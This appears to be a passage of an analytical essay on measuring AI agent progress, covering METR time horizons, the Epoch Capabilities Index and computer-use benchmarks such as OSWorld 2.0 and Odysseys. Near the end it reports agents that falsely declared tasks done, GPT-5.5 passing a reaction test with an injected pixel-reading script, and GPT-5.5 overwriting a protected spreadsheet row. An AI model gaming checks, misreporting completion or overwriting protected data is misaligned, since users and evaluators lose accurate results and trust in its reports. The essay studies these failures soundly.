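A wide range of difficulty also makes progress look slower. Suppose an agent succeeds 2%, 50% and 98% of the time on three equally common kinds of task, and the next model gains 1.0 log-odds on each. Its success rates are then 5%, 73% and 99%. The overall rate rises from 50% to 59%, a gain of only 0.37 log-odds. The figures in the table describe success across many tasks of a given length, so progress on a single task could be considerably faster. METR's results are also averages, so this affects both sides of the comparison, but perhaps not equally. A catalogue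 that runs from farming to law probably contains a wider range of difficulty than a suite of software tasks.

### Causes of real differences in pace

A fourfold gap between software and office work is probably too large for scoring and averaging to explain fully. The most popular explanation is that reinforcement learning requires a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. A program can run the tests on a piece of code thousands of times a day, but nobody can test a choice of research direction that often, because it may take months to show results.

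Epoch AI's results fit this account. Epoch AI found a speed-up in programming and mathematics but none on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems that models have to solve without outside tools. It notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of work. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before the new training methods, which is too little to detect most changes in pace.

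*How to game the METR plot* makes the same argument about METR's own tasks. It points out that most tasks of one to four hours in the original suite were hacking contests and machine learning problems, and that OpenAI has openly targeted such skills in its Codex coding models. An AI company could buy or generate similar problems for training even if it had no interest in METR's chart. METR conceded much of this in its January 2026 note on the limits of its method. AI companies can train on any task that a program can grade, so an evaluator who wants realistic scores needs gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones those companies train on.

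If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the pace should slow once companies can no longer quickly increase the computing power they use for it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of the January 2026 update, calculates that annual growth in horizons had risen from about threefold before 2024 to tenfold. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already take up a sizable share of computing budgets. No slowdown has appeared so far, since the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is still tenfold growth a year, but the forecast runs through 2027.

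The job survey provides some evidence against the training explanation. If models improved mainly where programs can check answers, they should have improved more in computer and mathematical occupations than in management and social services, but they improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations. This is only a partial test, because the newest models in the survey date from August 2025 and one-page answers don't draw on the multi-step coding skills that reinforcement learning develops. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, so these tasks have a training signal too.

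#### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update includes the most direct attempt to compare checkable work with work that requires judgment. The models did poorly at designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, which shows that they are worse at such tasks but not that they are improving more slowly. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

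That is progress, but we can't calculate a doubling time or a yearly gain in log-odds from two verbal grades a year apart. A grade above the bar also seems to conflict with the staff's verdict that none of the designs was useful, unless usefulness was a stricter standard. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. These tasks lack a reliable score that is easy to obtain, which makes it hard both to train on them and to measure progress.

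Results from inside OpenAI have a similar limitation. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks. Their success rate on complex inference coding was 25%. That gap of 2.4 log-odds equals about 16 months of progress at METR's software rate, even though both tasks are part of one company's technical work. The kind of task evidently matters at least as much as the field, but these figures cover a single point in time and don't show which kind is improving faster. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly, which is one of the few findings about pace, though it covers only four months. Naam also argues that scoring by program steers benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks.

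#### Messy tasks and slow feedback

METR tested a related explanation in its original 2025 paper. The team rated its tasks on 16 features that make work messy. According to the emptysqua.re review, these include irreversible mistakes, resources that each attempt uses up, uncertainty about whether one's own actions caused an event, and no easy way to tell whether one has succeeded. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and messiness hurt them more than people. But their success improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks.

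This is the best available test of whether messiness slows progress, and it showed no such effect. But every task in the suite was technical and had a scoring program, so even the messiest was suitable for reinforcement learning. The agents may have had trouble telling whether they had succeeded, but people training models on similar tasks would not. The result is therefore weak evidence about work in which nobody can tell for months whether a decision was good.

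Slow feedback could also help explain the slope for self-driving. A car that averages an hour between takeovers produces about a hundred failures to learn from in a hundred hours of driving, but a car that averages a hundred hours produces only about one. Each time the horizon doubles, engineers need about twice as much driving to observe the same number of failures, unless they can simulate the rare situations. Coding agents are easier to improve because their developers can keep replacing tasks the agents have mastered with harder ones. No study has tested this explanation, and Tesla is a single company with its own choice of sensors and computers.

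#### Perception and tools

Poor perception is the usual explanation for the short horizons in computer use, including in METR's January 2026 note. An agent that misreads a screen or misses a button can fail a task that requires no difficult thinking. The note also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

But poor perception explains a low starting point better than slow improvement. Computer-use agents were far behind coding agents in 2025 but improved about as quickly. If poor vision were the main obstacle, solving it should speed up growth until some other weakness limited progress. In principle, researchers could test this by giving several generations of models the same web tasks with and without perfect information about what is on the page, then comparing the success rates and how fast they grow.

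#### The choice of benchmarks

Differences in pace may also come from how designers choose benchmark tasks. The METR note says that METR staff, like most benchmark designers, mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. A benchmark built this way will show rapid progress almost by design, because if the designers guess well, success rises from near zero to near 100% soon after publication.

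The comparison in log-odds is consistent with this. The MIT researchers took their tasks from a catalogue of occupations, and Tesla's figures come from ordinary drivers. Nobody picked either set of tasks because models were about to solve them, and performance on both improved much more slowly than on METR's suite. But these sets also differ from METR's in scoring, subject and equipment, and GPT-4 screened out job tasks that a language model seemed unlikely to help with. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of selection from other effects.

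Timing errors are the best-studied possible cause of differences between trends, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that random ones matter little. No one has run a comparable test for training, feedback or the choice of tasks. To investigate the gap between software and office work, researchers could start by having experienced workers rate the same coding answers that a program has already scored. If their ratings produced a β near 0.1 and a slow yearly gain, human scoring would explain much of the fourfold difference.

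## What a common vertical axis would require

It is easy to plot coding agents and web-browsing agents on one chart, because both have horizons in minutes. A fair comparison between the two lines depends on five conditions:

1. Evaluators measure human time in the same way in both domains. Otherwise one line may be too high or too steep because of the clock alone.
2. Human time predicts how hard a task is for AI in both domains. Otherwise a horizon can grow tenfold while the agent hardly improves.
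3. The difficulty conversion, which turns human time into difficulty for an AI, is the same in both domains. Otherwise two agents with equal horizons can differ greatly in ability.
4. Equal steps up the axis are equal gains. Otherwise a shorter doubling time doesn't mean faster progress.
5. The tasks represent the domain. Otherwise the chart compares two benchmarks, and we learn little about coding or browsing in general.

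Coding and computer use fail the first condition, since METR timed hired professionals for coding but used the length of demonstrations for computer use. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, have tested the second and fourth conditions within software. Their October 2026 paper has a similar checklist for any scale that ties AI ability to an outside quantity such as human time. It adds the condition that one ability number per AI and one difficulty number per task are enough to describe the results. Nguyen and Fithian assume that this condition holds and that the time measurements and the choice of tasks are sound.

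### A flat stretch in the software scale

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They refitted METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, using a difficulty conversion *f* that can bend but never fall:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \cdot f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α is an AI's ability, and *f* and β are the same for every AI. If *f* is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a single success slope for all AIs. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller version in which each task's difficulty can fall above or below the curve. That version accounts for similarities between related tasks and for repeated runs that agree more often than chance would predict.

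The fitted conversion is nearly a straight line except for a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, so equal rises on METR's chart can require very different gains in ability.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. With a straight-line conversion and a β of 0.6, a tenfold rise in the horizon requires a gain of 2.0 log-odds. Suppose difficulty rises only a quarter as fast in the flat stretch, so that the rise from 3 minutes to 30 requires 0.5 log-odds and the rise from 30 minutes to five hours requires 2.0. If successive models gain 1.8 log-odds a year, METR's rate for software, the first rise will take just over three months and the second 13 months. The horizon's doubling time will lengthen from one month to four even though the models keep improving at the same rate.

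The evidence for the bend is good. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results on each group from a curve fitted to the other four. Both of their versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the recalculated horizons for these AIs fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs the curves nearly coincide, so the bend changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points. But because Nguyen and Fithian take the recorded human times as given, part of the flat stretch could come from how METR timed people.

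#### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian call the second condition predictiveness. Suppose one AI has a 3-minute horizon and its successor has a 30-minute horizon. If the successor succeeds on 55% of 3-minute tasks, and the older AI on 45% of 30-minute tasks, the tenfold jump in horizon comes from a difference of five percentage points in success rate at each length. To look for such cases, Nguyen and Fithian compare how steeply difficulty rises with human time with how widely tasks scatter around that trend. Their threshold is the steepness at which human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite as a whole meets this threshold, but its tasks between 2 and 30 minutes don't.

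Comparability is their term for whether a step of a given size means the same everywhere on the scale. They chose seven task lengths, measured in human time, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, each about four times the last. For each length, they plotted the AIs' log-odds of success against release date. If every fourfold increase in length added the same difficulty, the seven lines would be evenly spaced, but the lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon, on tasks of any length.

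Even a perfectly straight conversion would make the steps equal only in difficulty. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, points out that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can delegate. An AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that each take a person longer to sort out.

#### Minutes as a label for ability

Nguyen and Fithian's fit also gives each AI an ability score α, which has no unit. When they rescaled these scores to METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Nguyen and Fithian's own recalculated horizons matched visibly less closely.

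METR's straight line converts ability into minutes at a fixed rate, and the estimate of an AI's ability depends on its results on every task, including the many outside the flat stretch. METR's horizons are therefore close to a score on the whole suite, expressed in minutes. The growth they show is still real, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that it is exponential. But this weakens comparisons with other domains, because coding and web-browsing scores come from different sets of tasks and are connected only by being expressed in minutes.

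### One difficulty conversion for two domains

If difficulty can level off at some task lengths in software, it could level off at different lengths in web browsing, or rise at a different rate throughout. As with timing errors, a constant factor between the domains would shift the horizons but not change their doubling time, while a difference in steepness would change both. If each doubling of human time adds half as much difficulty in browsing as in coding, the same gain in ability doubles the browsing horizon twice as many times.

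The best evidence for a shared conversion comes from *BRIDGE*, which estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, using METR's suite and four other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, difficulty was close to linear in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. *BRIDGE* then used this relationship to estimate human times on the other benchmarks without timing anyone. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates rose with engineers' own time ranges. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking contests, 92.3% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the first human solver's time.

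The Cybench result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers left out every problem that no model had solved, and those are the most likely to be unusually hard for AI given their length. A shared conversion is hard to reconcile with Peters's short cybersecurity horizons, which are based on the same kind of first-solve times. BRIDGE also found that as estimated human time increased, success fell less steeply on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from many occupations, than on software tasks.

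For web browsing, a more basic problem is that BRIDGE assumes the same conversion from AI difficulty to human time as in programming, which is what we want to test. If a browsing task takes a person two minutes but is as hard for AI as a two-hour programming task, BRIDGE would estimate that the browsing task takes a person two hours, hiding the difference between the domains. Testing the assumption requires timing people on the browsing tasks.

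*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, includes human completion times. It contains 108 computer-use tasks, many of which involve several websites or programs, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The researchers counted a task as hard for agents if five AI models earned less than 30% of the available credit on average, and as easy if they earned more than 70%. Of the tasks that take people over two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of tasks that take 30 minutes to two hours and 44.4% of those under 30 minutes. Tasks that take people longer therefore tend to be harder for agents, but only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for them.

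The exceptions tend to involve perception and timing. In one task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a travel site. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent works from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Agents took more steps on tasks that took people longer, as METR's approach would predict, but their success was less closely related to human time. The researchers conclude that horizon trends from software "transfer only partially" to computer use.

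This result rests on few tasks and on estimated human times. The shares for the shortest group are exact ninths (one, four and four), so that group probably contains only nine or 18 tasks. If the pattern is right, the computer-use conversion is too high at the short end, because even brief tasks demand skills that agents lack. Computer-use horizons could then stay very short for a long time and jump once agents acquire those skills. A straight-line forecast would miss the jump if it were fitted to the slow period, and would greatly overestimate later progress if it were fitted to the jump.

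### Other candidates for the axis

Human time isn't the only possible axis. The alternatives avoid some of its problems, at a price:

| Vertical axis | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Human time at 50% success | Familiar units that run from seconds to months | Timed people, and a conversion that both domains share |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No human timing; one scale for old and new benchmarks | Arbitrary units; no way to compare the pace of different domains |
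| Log-odds on fixed tasks | No human timing; a direct measure of improvement | Tasks that stay neither too easy nor too hard; no indication of what agents can do |
| Years behind the leading domain | No need for equal steps | Minutes that mean the same in both domains |
| Time between failures | A natural measure for continuous work | A steady failure rate |

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-developed alternative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. To get around the short useful life of any single benchmark, they link benchmarks through the models that took several of them. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and another has scores on B and C, then B puts all three benchmarks and both models on one scale. The formula is another logistic curve:

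$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\,(C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They did not use human completion times or release dates.

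The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. It also compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 extra points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

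The main argument for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Part of this agreement arises simply because the models were released years apart, and a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything.

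Capability scores also follow METR's horizons fairly closely. Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.85 between the scores and the logarithm of the horizon. Their conversion gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, close to METR's estimates. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched.

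However, the index has a serious limitation for comparing coding with web browsing. Epoch AI publishes versions for software, mathematics and cybersecurity, but its *Domain-specific ECI* says that nobody should use them to compare long-term trends, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

The benchmark slopes help explain why. Suppose that while the general index rises by 10 points, models gain 2.1 log-odds on a coding benchmark and 0.8 on a browsing benchmark. The fit gives these benchmarks slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Epoch AI keeps those slopes when it calculates capability in each domain, so it divides each gain by its benchmark's slope and gets 10 points for both. The faster progress in coding is captured in the coding benchmark's steeper slope and no longer appears in the trend.

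A single number also hides differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second factor, which was only borderline significant, separates agent and computer-use tasks from vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models are at one end of this factor and several OpenAI models are at the other, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar pattern for software and mathematics, though the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

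One factor may account for so much because models have a single underlying ability, in which case work that improves coding should also improve browsing. Or the skills may be separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate skills, since a company that concentrated on agentic coding didn't also get exceptional mathematics performance. If the skills are separate, a shared trend will last only as long as developers keep investing in each of them.

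#### Log-odds, years behind and time between failures

Log-odds on fixed tasks would keep the difference in pace that the index removes. But a set of tasks is useful only while models get some right and some wrong, so evaluators would have to join several sets to cover several years, and would then face the same linking problem as Ho and colleagues. A gain of one unit of log-odds also gives no information about the tasks, which could be two-minute forms or two-day projects.

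Measuring how many years one domain is behind another doesn't require equal steps on the vertical axis, an advantage the other axes lack. We find the horizon that computer-use agents have now and look up when software agents passed it. Stretching part of the vertical axis moves both lines at that height together, so the date stays the same. In early 2025, for example, computer-use horizons were around two minutes, which GPT-4 had already passed on software in March 2023. That is a lag of at least two years, in line with METR's estimate.

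This method still requires a minute of task length to mean the same thing in both domains, but it tolerates moderate errors. If computer-use tasks take people four times as long as recorded, the gap shrinks by two doublings, or eight months at four months per doubling. Browsing agents will reach today's coding level two years from now only if they improve along the same path as coding agents did, so the lag should not be treated as a forecast.

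Time between failures suits work without a natural end, such as driving or watching an inbox. A single average describes such work well if failures come at a steady rate, but Zhao showed that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that they do. The failures must also be comparable. A driver taking over for a moment and an agent buying the wrong plane ticket each count as one failure, but the wrong ticket may be much harder to put right.

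### The case against any common axis

All these proposals assume that a scale for AI capability exists and only needs to be found. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 critique of METR's measure, questions this, arguing that tasks can be difficult in many ways and that time can't put them all in one order. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The results from *OSWorld 2.0* fit this objection well, because a drifting pop-up and a long debugging session also differ in kind.

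A separate objection is that measurements can rank models without showing how far apart they are. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model whose score rises by 20 percentage points solves 60 more of them, but the same rise could come from a broad advance in mathematics or from learning one skill that happens to solve 60 similar problems.

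The post treats time horizons as a more natural unit, but the objection applies to them too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had about 720. If every minute counts equally, that upgrade was a larger advance than all earlier AI progress. On METR's logarithmic axis, it was a little over one doubling. That seems more sensible, but METR's data can't show that a doubling is the right unit of progress.

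The choice of unit affects whether progress looks linear or exponential. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Their formula for converting capability to time horizons turns the same trend into a 7.6-fold increase every year. Both descriptions are correct and are based on largely the same models.

The Epoch AI FAQ states that equal steps on its index should, in theory, be equally impressive. But the size of those steps depends on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve could fit about as well and space the models differently. New benchmarks also influence the trend, since designers write them to separate the best models of the day. If designers turn to reasoning problems just as developers start training models for reasoning, progress may seem to speed up on several scales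 at once. Agreement between those scales would then be weak evidence that the acceleration is real.

The choice of tasks is a problem for every axis. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes the familiar objection that benchmarks favor problems that are easy to score and train on, but using realistic tasks doesn't remove the problem. About 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* came from a small group of trained annotators, who drew on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. Each task may be realistic, but together they are not necessarily a representative sample of what people do on computers.

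### What a rough scale can still show

In the comments on *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, one reader replies that METR's trend doesn't need a theory of difficulty. The reader compares it to scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's prediction errors as developers increase its size, data and computing power. Researchers rely on that regularity without knowing from first principles why lower error brings so many useful skills. A trend in horizons can likewise be useful for prediction even if "horizon" isn't a deep property of minds.

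This is a good reply to the objection about kinds of difficulty, but it supports predictions only where researchers have observed the regularity. Another commenter considers METR's work on other fields modest evidence that doubling times of a few months are common, but almost no evidence about how well AI will perform in an untested field at a given date. That is a fair reading, and a common axis is much better at showing how fast AI is improving than how well it performs.

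Kwa defends METR by arguing that when horizons span several orders of magnitude, even large errors in individual estimates hardly change the slope. Kwa gives the example of GPT-2, whose horizon could have been half a second or three seconds without much effect on the trend. If it was three seconds, the horizon doubled 12.6 times between GPT-2's release in February 2019 and that of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or once every 6.4 months. If it was half a second, the horizon doubled 15.2 times, or once every 5.3 months. Making the GPT-2 estimate six times smaller therefore shortens the doubling time by less than a fifth. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a small part of the same range, so it too has little effect on the long-run rate.

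The defense is weaker for the future because nobody knows what shape the conversion will take. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for longer tasks to continue the straight line, and tests on METR's current suite can't reveal a bend beyond its longest tasks. Kwa also mentions an argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, so doublings must eventually come faster and faster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes this effect in its model. In January 2026, Kwa noted that changing only the assumed speed-up could move the model's date for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

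Kwa's argument offers little reassurance about computer use, even for past progress, because the record is so short. Suppose the horizon doubles four times in 16 months, a 16-fold rise. If the first estimate is wrong by up to a factor of six in either direction, the true number of doublings could be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.6, and the doubling time from 2.4 to 11 months. A flat stretch as wide as the one in software could account for nearly all of the apparent growth. A large gap between coding and computer use would still be easy to see, but a twofold difference in their pace could be an artifact of the scale.

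## A coding forecast tested on web and computer-use agents

To forecast how often a web-browsing agent will succeed, we need a starting horizon, a doubling time, a success slope and a target success rate. The starting horizon must come from computer-use tasks, because METR's 2025 comparison found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software. The doubling time is the input we can best borrow from coding, since METR found similar rates of progress in both domains. We need to measure the success slope β again, because it ranges from about 0.08 to well above 0.6 across the kinds of work studied so far. The target success rate depends on the job, since a failure rate that is acceptable in an agent that collects holiday ideas would be unacceptable in one that transfers money.

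### The forecast for June 2026

METR's estimates put the best computer-use agents at a horizon of about two minutes in March 2025. After 15 months of doubling every four months, METR's rate for software since 2024, the horizon would be

$$2 \cdot 2^{15/4} \approx 27 \text{ minutes}$$

With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the forecast would be about 9 minutes. A forecaster who also used the software horizon of 100 minutes would have predicted 22 hours.

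Scores from June 2026 allow a rough check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the current version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. On *OSWorld 2.0*, where the median task takes about 1.6 hours (96 minutes), it completed 20.6%. In log-odds, these scores are 1.62 and −1.35. Two minutes must double 5.58 times to reach 96, so

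$$\beta = \frac{1.62 + 1.35}{5.58} \approx 0.53$$

$$h = 2 \cdot 2^{1.62/0.53} \approx 17 \text{ minutes}$$

This horizon falls between the two forecasts and corresponds to a doubling every 4.9 months. The slope is close to METR's average of 0.6 for software. The doubling time from coding therefore worked reasonably well for this forecast, but using coding's horizon level as well would have given an answer about 80 times too high.

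An earlier model fits the same pattern. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) reports 72.7% on OSWorld for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR's shortcut for overall scores converts this to a horizon of about 8 minutes, using its adjusted task length of 155 seconds and a β of 0.6. The forecasts for that month are 13 minutes with the faster doubling and 6 minutes with the slower.

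### Weaknesses of the check

The calculation treats every task in a benchmark as if it had the median length. If OSWorld-Verified instead contained equal numbers of 30-second, two-minute and eight-minute tasks, and the OSWorld 2.0 tasks were spread over lengths from 20 minutes to four hours, matching both scores would require a β of about 0.66, but the horizon would still be about 16 minutes. The slope is therefore less certain than the horizon.

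The human task times also come from different sources in the two benchmarks. The OSWorld times are the lengths of demonstrations. For OSWorld 2.0, two annotators gave each task a time range, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the researchers combined the midpoints. The horizon is 11 minutes if these estimates are twice as long as they should be, and 24 minutes if they are half as long.

The starting point is also uncertain, because a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than 100 minutes could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 minutes. Growth from 1 minute to 24 would mean a doubling every 3.3 months, and growth from 2.5 minutes to 11 would mean a doubling every 6.9 months, so the check can't distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of almost seven.

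Scoring makes the largest difference. A task in OSWorld 2.0 has 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete it. The benchmark also awards partial credit, of which Opus 4.8 earned 54.8%. Replacing the 20.6% with that figure in the same calculation gives a horizon of 2.7 hours. But partial credit isn't a probability of success, and a travel claim with one missing receipt may be worth nothing to the person filing it. Epoch AI also charts complete successes, though it keeps the partial scores in its data.

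Finally, the tasks differ in more than length. The original OSWorld tasks rarely involve more than one or two programs, while three quarters of those in OSWorld 2.0 involve at least two in practice. A β calculated across the two benchmarks therefore combines the effect of length with the effects of other changes.

### Success by task length in OSWorld 2.0

Results within OSWorld 2.0 help separate these effects, because its tasks range from under 45 minutes to six hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a figure R&D World (2026) lists among launch results. The two-benchmark calculation with these scores gives a β of 0.57 and a horizon of about 10 minutes. The last column shows what that curve predicts if typical tasks in the five groups take 20, 65, 110, 150 and 240 minutes.

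| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Predicted for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 17% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 12% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The prediction is more accurate than we would expect from such a crude method. Its largest error is on the shortest tasks, where it predicts about nine successes and GPT-5.5 had six, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the actual success rates hardly fall over the first three groups and then drop sharply, which a logistic curve can't reproduce. Each group has at most six successes, so we can't tell whether this pattern is a real feature of computer use.

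The low scores on the shortest tasks matter more for anyone planning to use these agents. A person finishes those tasks in less than 45 minutes, yet Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed at least three quarters of them. The benchmark also compared difficulty for humans and agents, and few of the tasks that people find quick were easy for agents. If length were the only obstacle, the two models' scores should have risen more on the shorter tasks.

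### How agents fail on long workflows

One task in OSWorld 2.0 asks the agent to claim travel expenses for a conference and a talk. The agent has to find the right account codes in a policy document, match receipts in an inbox with charges in a bank account, and look up an employee number in an old expense report. It then has to prepare attachments and fill in the form. In one run, an agent submitted the claim after 493 steps in five applications. Some locations for daily allowances were wrong and a few images were missing, so the run earned only 76% of the credit and counts as a failure under complete scoring.

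Such near misses are common. On the tasks that Opus 4.8 didn't complete, it still earned an average of 43% of the credit. The researchers also labeled each run of four other models by what went wrong, using GPT-5.5 for the first pass and people to verify the labels. A run could have several labels:

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Final result not exactly as required | 92 of 108 runs | 91 |
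| Stopped too early or wrongly declared the task done | 90 | 86 |
| Lost track of the plan or goal | 52 | 58 |
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 22 | 50 |
| Ran out of steps or time | 1 | 26 |

GPT-5.5 almost never ran out of steps, and its score was about the same with a limit of 150, 300 or 500 steps. It stopped because it treated unfinished work as finished. The models spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

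Both models had particular trouble with information that was missing from the instructions or changed during the task. In a purchase-order task, new chat messages changed the budget and the approved vendors while the agent was working, but agents often kept following the rules they had read first. In another task, weaker models submitted an incomplete visa application when they should have asked the user for the missing financial evidence.

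The original OSWorld paper found inaccurate mouse clicks in most of the failures it examined, whereas OSWorld 2.0 reports that agents now carry out individual actions well but lose track of the task as a whole. Inaccurate clicking was probably a large part of the early gap between coding and computer use. Fixing it may explain some of the rapid rise on short tasks, but it won't explain further progress on long ones.

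Coding skill does help directly, because many agents turn computer-use tasks into programming tasks. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, application interfaces or direct file edits in 77 of the 108 tasks. In a browser game meant to test fast reactions, it inserted a script into the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. It passed, but the score is not evidence that the agent itself could react to a changing screen. This approach can also cause errors. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. A rise in computer-use scores may therefore partly reflect progress in coding, and that part will carry over only to sites and programs that agents can control this way.

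### Long tasks on the live web

OSWorld 2.0 uses copies of websites so that every run starts from the same state. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the live internet instead. They asked 248 people in the United States and Britain to label tasks in their browsing histories, then used a language model to join related tasks into longer ones. They also wrote some tasks themselves and had a model generate others from examples. The final 200 tasks include comparing products across shops, planning trips, and building a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons in New York with each surgeon's profile open in a tab.

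Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied every requirement on 44.5% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 on 33.5%. Difficulty made an enormous difference:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| Medium | 46 | 71.7% | 58.7% |
| Hard | 109 | 11.0% | 3.7% |

Jang and colleagues assigned difficulty by the number of planned steps and websites. They didn't time people, so the results can't give a horizon, but the results do show how strongly an overall score depends on the mix of tasks. With equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, Opus 4.6 would have scored 60%.

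The 100-step limit also affected the scores. Opus 4.6 reached it on 39% of tasks, often because it kept gathering information and never began the document the user wanted. It completed many more tasks in a further test with 200 steps. On several tasks, GPT-5.4 instead wrote a detailed and correct plan and then stopped after a few steps. Both models scored zero on tasks with many parallel parts, such as planning a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums.

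Dividing up the work helps with tasks of this kind. Koh and colleagues built a system in which a manager model splits a task into parts, gives them to several agents working at once and revises the plan as results arrive. With the open model Qwen3.6-27B in every role, the system raised success on Odysseys from 8.5% to 32.0%. That gain of 1.6 log-odds, achieved without a better model, equals almost 11 months of progress at METR's software rate. On the shorter tasks in OSWorld, the system raised success only from 43.8% to 44.9%.

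This complicates using a success slope measured elsewhere. An improvement that helps mainly on long tasks flattens the success curve, so β describes the whole system, including the software around the model. A β measured on single agents may be too steep for a system that manages several agents, even if both use the same model.

### Finding information and operating websites

"Web browsing" covers two kinds of work that agents do very differently. In one, the agent searches for information, reads it and returns an answer. In the other, the agent operates a website by adding items to a cart, submitting forms or sending payments, and it succeeds only if the site ends up in the right state.

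BrowseComp, a benchmark from 2025, tests the search side. Its questions require agents to combine facts from several places on the open web. As Jang and colleagues point out, agents can work on them through text or programming interfaces without using the screen, and the benchmark scores only the final answer. R&D World lists these results from June 2026:

| Model | BrowseComp, one agent | BrowseComp, several agents | OSWorld-Verified |
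|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 85.0% |
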